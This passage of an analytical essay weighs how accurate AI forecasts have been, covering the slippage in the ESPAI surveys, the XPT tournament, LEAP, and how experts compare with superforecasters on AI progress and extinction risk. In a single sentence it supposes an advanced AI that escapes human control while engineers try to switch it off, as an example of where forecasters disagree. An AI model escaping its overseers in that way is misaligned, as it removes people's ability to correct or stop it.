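A forecast can also look bad before anyone can check it, if it keeps moving. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that 27 of the 32 milestone dates had moved later, with a median slip of three years over the six years between surveys. He relates this to "Platt's Law", the observation that people always put transformative AI about thirty years away. The forecast of 2054, made at the end of 2024, was also thirty years out. Every date would have slipped by six years if respondents were naming a comfortable distance, and none would have slipped if they had a fixed year in mind and no news had changed it. The median slip was halfway between the two.

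Some of this slippage is less embarrassing than it looks. The forecasts for eight milestones moved later by only one year, from 2026 to 2027, because "ten years away" had become "five years away". Respondents had shortened their estimates about as much as they should, then rounded to the nearest round number. The largest revisions were towards earlier dates, by 29 years for publishable theorems and 24 years for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. For the theorems, at least, the revised forecast was still too late.

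Then came the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, over what AI Impacts called an "eventful fourteen months". Critics can read this as poor foresight. A good forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster can anticipate, so the expected value of tomorrow's probability should equal today's:

E[P(tomorrow)] = P(today).

When forecasters use all the evidence available to them, nobody can predict in which direction they will revise their forecasts. The respondents' forecasts shifted by 13 years in fourteen months, so either very surprising evidence appeared in that time or their earlier answers neglected evidence they could have used. The 2022 survey gives some support to the second explanation, because respondents gave wrong dates for milestones that AI had already reached.

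The shift in forecasts between the two surveys can be defended as a response to a large surprise. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and it could immediately do several things that respondents had expected to take years. Researchers who kept their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after that would have been ignoring relevant evidence. The 2022 respondents were also very unsure when HLMI would arrive, and people that unsure should change their forecasts a lot in response to news like this.

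Both accounts are probably partly true. If researchers had updated by the right amount in 2023, their later forecasts should overestimate progress in some cases and underestimate it in others. The errors visible so far are mostly underestimates. The mathematics forecast was far too late, and the AI experts in Todd's comparison generally expected too little progress. This suggests that researchers revised in the right direction but not by enough. However, the evidence is weaker than the number of missed forecasts implies, because they all come from one period of fast progress.

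### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The resolved forecasts can't establish that researchers' long-range forecasts tend to predict events too late, or that HLMI will therefore come well before 2047. A forecast of an event thirty or fifty years away can resolve this soon only if the event comes early, so any that are accurate or too optimistic are still open. Some forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's older collection erred in the other direction, giving dates for human-level AI that passed without it. HLMI also requires much that a mathematical proof does not, including physical work, and folding laundry was among the milestones that were overdue in 2023.

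The record is an even worse reason to dismiss warnings that advanced AI may arrive soon. If the errors since 2022 are a guide, it will arrive earlier than the surveys predict. If they show only that researchers are unreliable, it makes sense to spread the probability over a wider range of years, which makes both early and late arrival more likely. As an illustration, a bell curve centred on 2047 with a standard deviation of ten years gives a 14% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2036. Doubling the standard deviation to reflect less trust in the forecast raises that chance to 29%.

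## How AI experts compare with superforecasters

If forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of AI, as the case against the surveys suggests, superforecasters should predict AI better than AI experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked both groups the same questions in two projects, and so far the superforecasters have not proved more accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It drew 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts, and the combined group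 debated and forecast again.

These participants could earn money by being right, whereas AI Impacts pays ESPAI respondents regardless of their answers. The institute promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and bonuses for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on those questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

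The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

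The more than tenfold gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and ESPAI's 5% may partly reflect different questions, since ESPAI's also cover permanent disempowerment. A common argument for low estimates in the tournament was that AI would struggle to kill people in remote places, which is no reason to doubt that humanity could lose control of its future. The gap between the tournament's own groups is a fairer comparison, because both answered the same question.

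Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate hardly narrowed that gap. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

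The format may be partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates known only by their usernames. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Some of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio fell only from about nine to six, so most of the gap remained when everyone assumed the same technology. These figures are rough because only about two dozen experts answered. When the institute asked participants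 to suppose a year of economic growth above 15% instead of AGI, the ratio was three.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran another project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The gap is so wide partly because the project brought together people from opposing camps.

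### Scores on the questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

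However, the typical participant was no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, much as in Tetlock's earlier work. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports pooling answers. But even the pooled forecasts were no more accurate than extending the current trend.

The two groups were not equally accurate on AI. The institute compared the probabilities that each had given to four outcomes that later occurred. Three were scores on tests for language models: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

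| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Brier score, where lower is better, the experts get (1 − 0.214)² ≈ 0.62 for the MATH result and the superforecasters get (1 − 0.093)² ≈ 0.82. Over all four outcomes the averages are 0.58 and 0.82, so the experts did better than the superforecasters but much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The comparison with 50% is a little harsh, because the bar for the three tests was whatever score AI reached, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would often have given AI less than a 50% chance of reaching it.

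Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had commissioned forecasts of these tests since 2021, ranked the groups the same way two years earlier. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) also suggests one reason for the experts' lead. In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. In their initial forecasts, made at about that time, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva. Following the news in a field is an advantage, but it helps much less with a forecast about 2060.

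Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts, and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus, above those of both tournament groups. His median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the experts', but he gave a higher probability to a very high score, which he attributed to practice at calibration. This is weak evidence, because he was grading himself and on only two tests. Still, it fits the idea that subject knowledge helps a forecaster estimate the median, while forecasting practice helps them judge how wide the range around it should be.

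A less flattering explanation is that experts tend to expect rapid progress whatever the field. In the same tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. If people who work on a technology generally expect a lot from it, their forecasts may look insightful when progress is fast and wishful when it is slow. The tournament's results can't separate this explanation from the one based on experts' knowledge of AI.

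### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy, using the scores from 2024 and 2025, and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the scores give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a result can favour one camp over another only if the camps gave it different probabilities. People who were very worried about AI made short-range forecasts similar to other people's. Two people can agree about next year's test scores even if one thinks an advanced AI would escape human control and the other thinks engineers would switch it off. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI.

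Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters were better at this than the experts, which could count in favour of their forecasts. But their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Predicting what peers will say about 2100 is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

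Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar lack of connection in another survey. Around the end of 2024, 421 people who followed AI closely, most of them early in their careers, made forecasts for 2025. Their forecasts were close on most AI tests. For example, their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were less accurate on revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion a year on an annualised basis, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A good record on ESPAI's near-term milestones might therefore be little help in deciding whose HLMI dates to believe.

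The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the groups clearly differ on at least one of them. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

### The panel since 2025

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has many more questions about AI. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

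*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that AI experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and that where they don't, the experts usually expect more progress. The panel's computer scientists also give similar forecasts to its economists and policy specialists. This is evidence against the view that technical knowledge is what makes a forecast of AI valuable, and it fits Tetlock's results for specialists. But members of the public expected less progress than the experts on most questions, so following AI closely seems to change people's forecasts, even if their exact specialism doesn't.

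AI has already overtaken several of the experts' forecasts, or nearly so:

| Measure | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

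The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The third forecast is harder to excuse. The record was 1.5 hours when the institute opened that survey on April 20, and it doubled within three weeks.

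Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months to arrive.

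Todd's ranking is evidence against the claim that forecasting skill matters most, but it doesn't show that knowledge matters most. When nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, the people who predict the most progress will usually look the most accurate, whether they know more or are just more enthusiastic. Company leaders have a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

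The institute may be partly to blame for one of the misses. Todd writes that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The institute had shown its panel a starting figure of 2%, taken from an economics paper. A later version of that paper implied about 4.1%, so anyone who reasoned upwards from 2% would have come out too low.

Superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more than the experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Revising quickly is part of what makes someone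 a superforecaster, but the superforecasters also started from a lower average here.

By that spring the groups' dates for AGI were almost the same. Both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same assumption, experts were 75% sure it would happen by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' even-odds date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

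This is later than the 2047 that ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI in 2023, although LEAP's version of AGI looks easier to reach. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, and may cost up to five times as much as the human. HLMI must do every task, including physical ones, and be cheaper than a human. A panel may take a year or two to agree that the technology has arrived, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. More likely, the answer depends heavily on which experts are surveyed and how the question is framed.

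AI systems now match superforecasters on standard short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Their accuracy on long-range questions is untested. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress.

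### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would then pick each as the best match. It initially reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The post argued that respondents might take rapid change as their starting point because the survey offered no slower scenario. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the "best matching" wording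 covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The post also pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability, and the blogger titotal explains at length the error of confusing the two in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but only the second thinks there is a 23% chance that the panel will call the world's progress rapid. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The complaint about the missing slower option still stands, since nobody has asked the question with one included. Neither problem affects LEAP's forecasts of test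 scores, because experts there predict a number that anyone can later look up.

### How far the comparison carries over to ESPAI

The tournament's evidence on AI comes from four outcomes. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and the ratios for the other three were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The same improvement in language models contributed to all four. If they are treated as a single event, a reader who started out trusting both groups equally should favour the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios would raise that to about 65 to 1, but only independent outcomes would justify doing so.

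The experts also differed from the people who answer ESPAI. About 42% of the experts in the tournament said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Ties to this movement may have raised the experts' estimates of extinction risk, and perhaps their expectations of progress too. LEAP, unlike ESPAI, recruits prominent people whom a government might consult.

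The effort experts put into their forecasts also differs. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. He became more optimistic about experts after seeing their forecasts in the tournament, where they worked out formal probabilities with some money at stake. ESPAI's short questionnaire falls somewhere between hallway conversations and the tournament, since it collects probabilities but doesn't reward accuracy.
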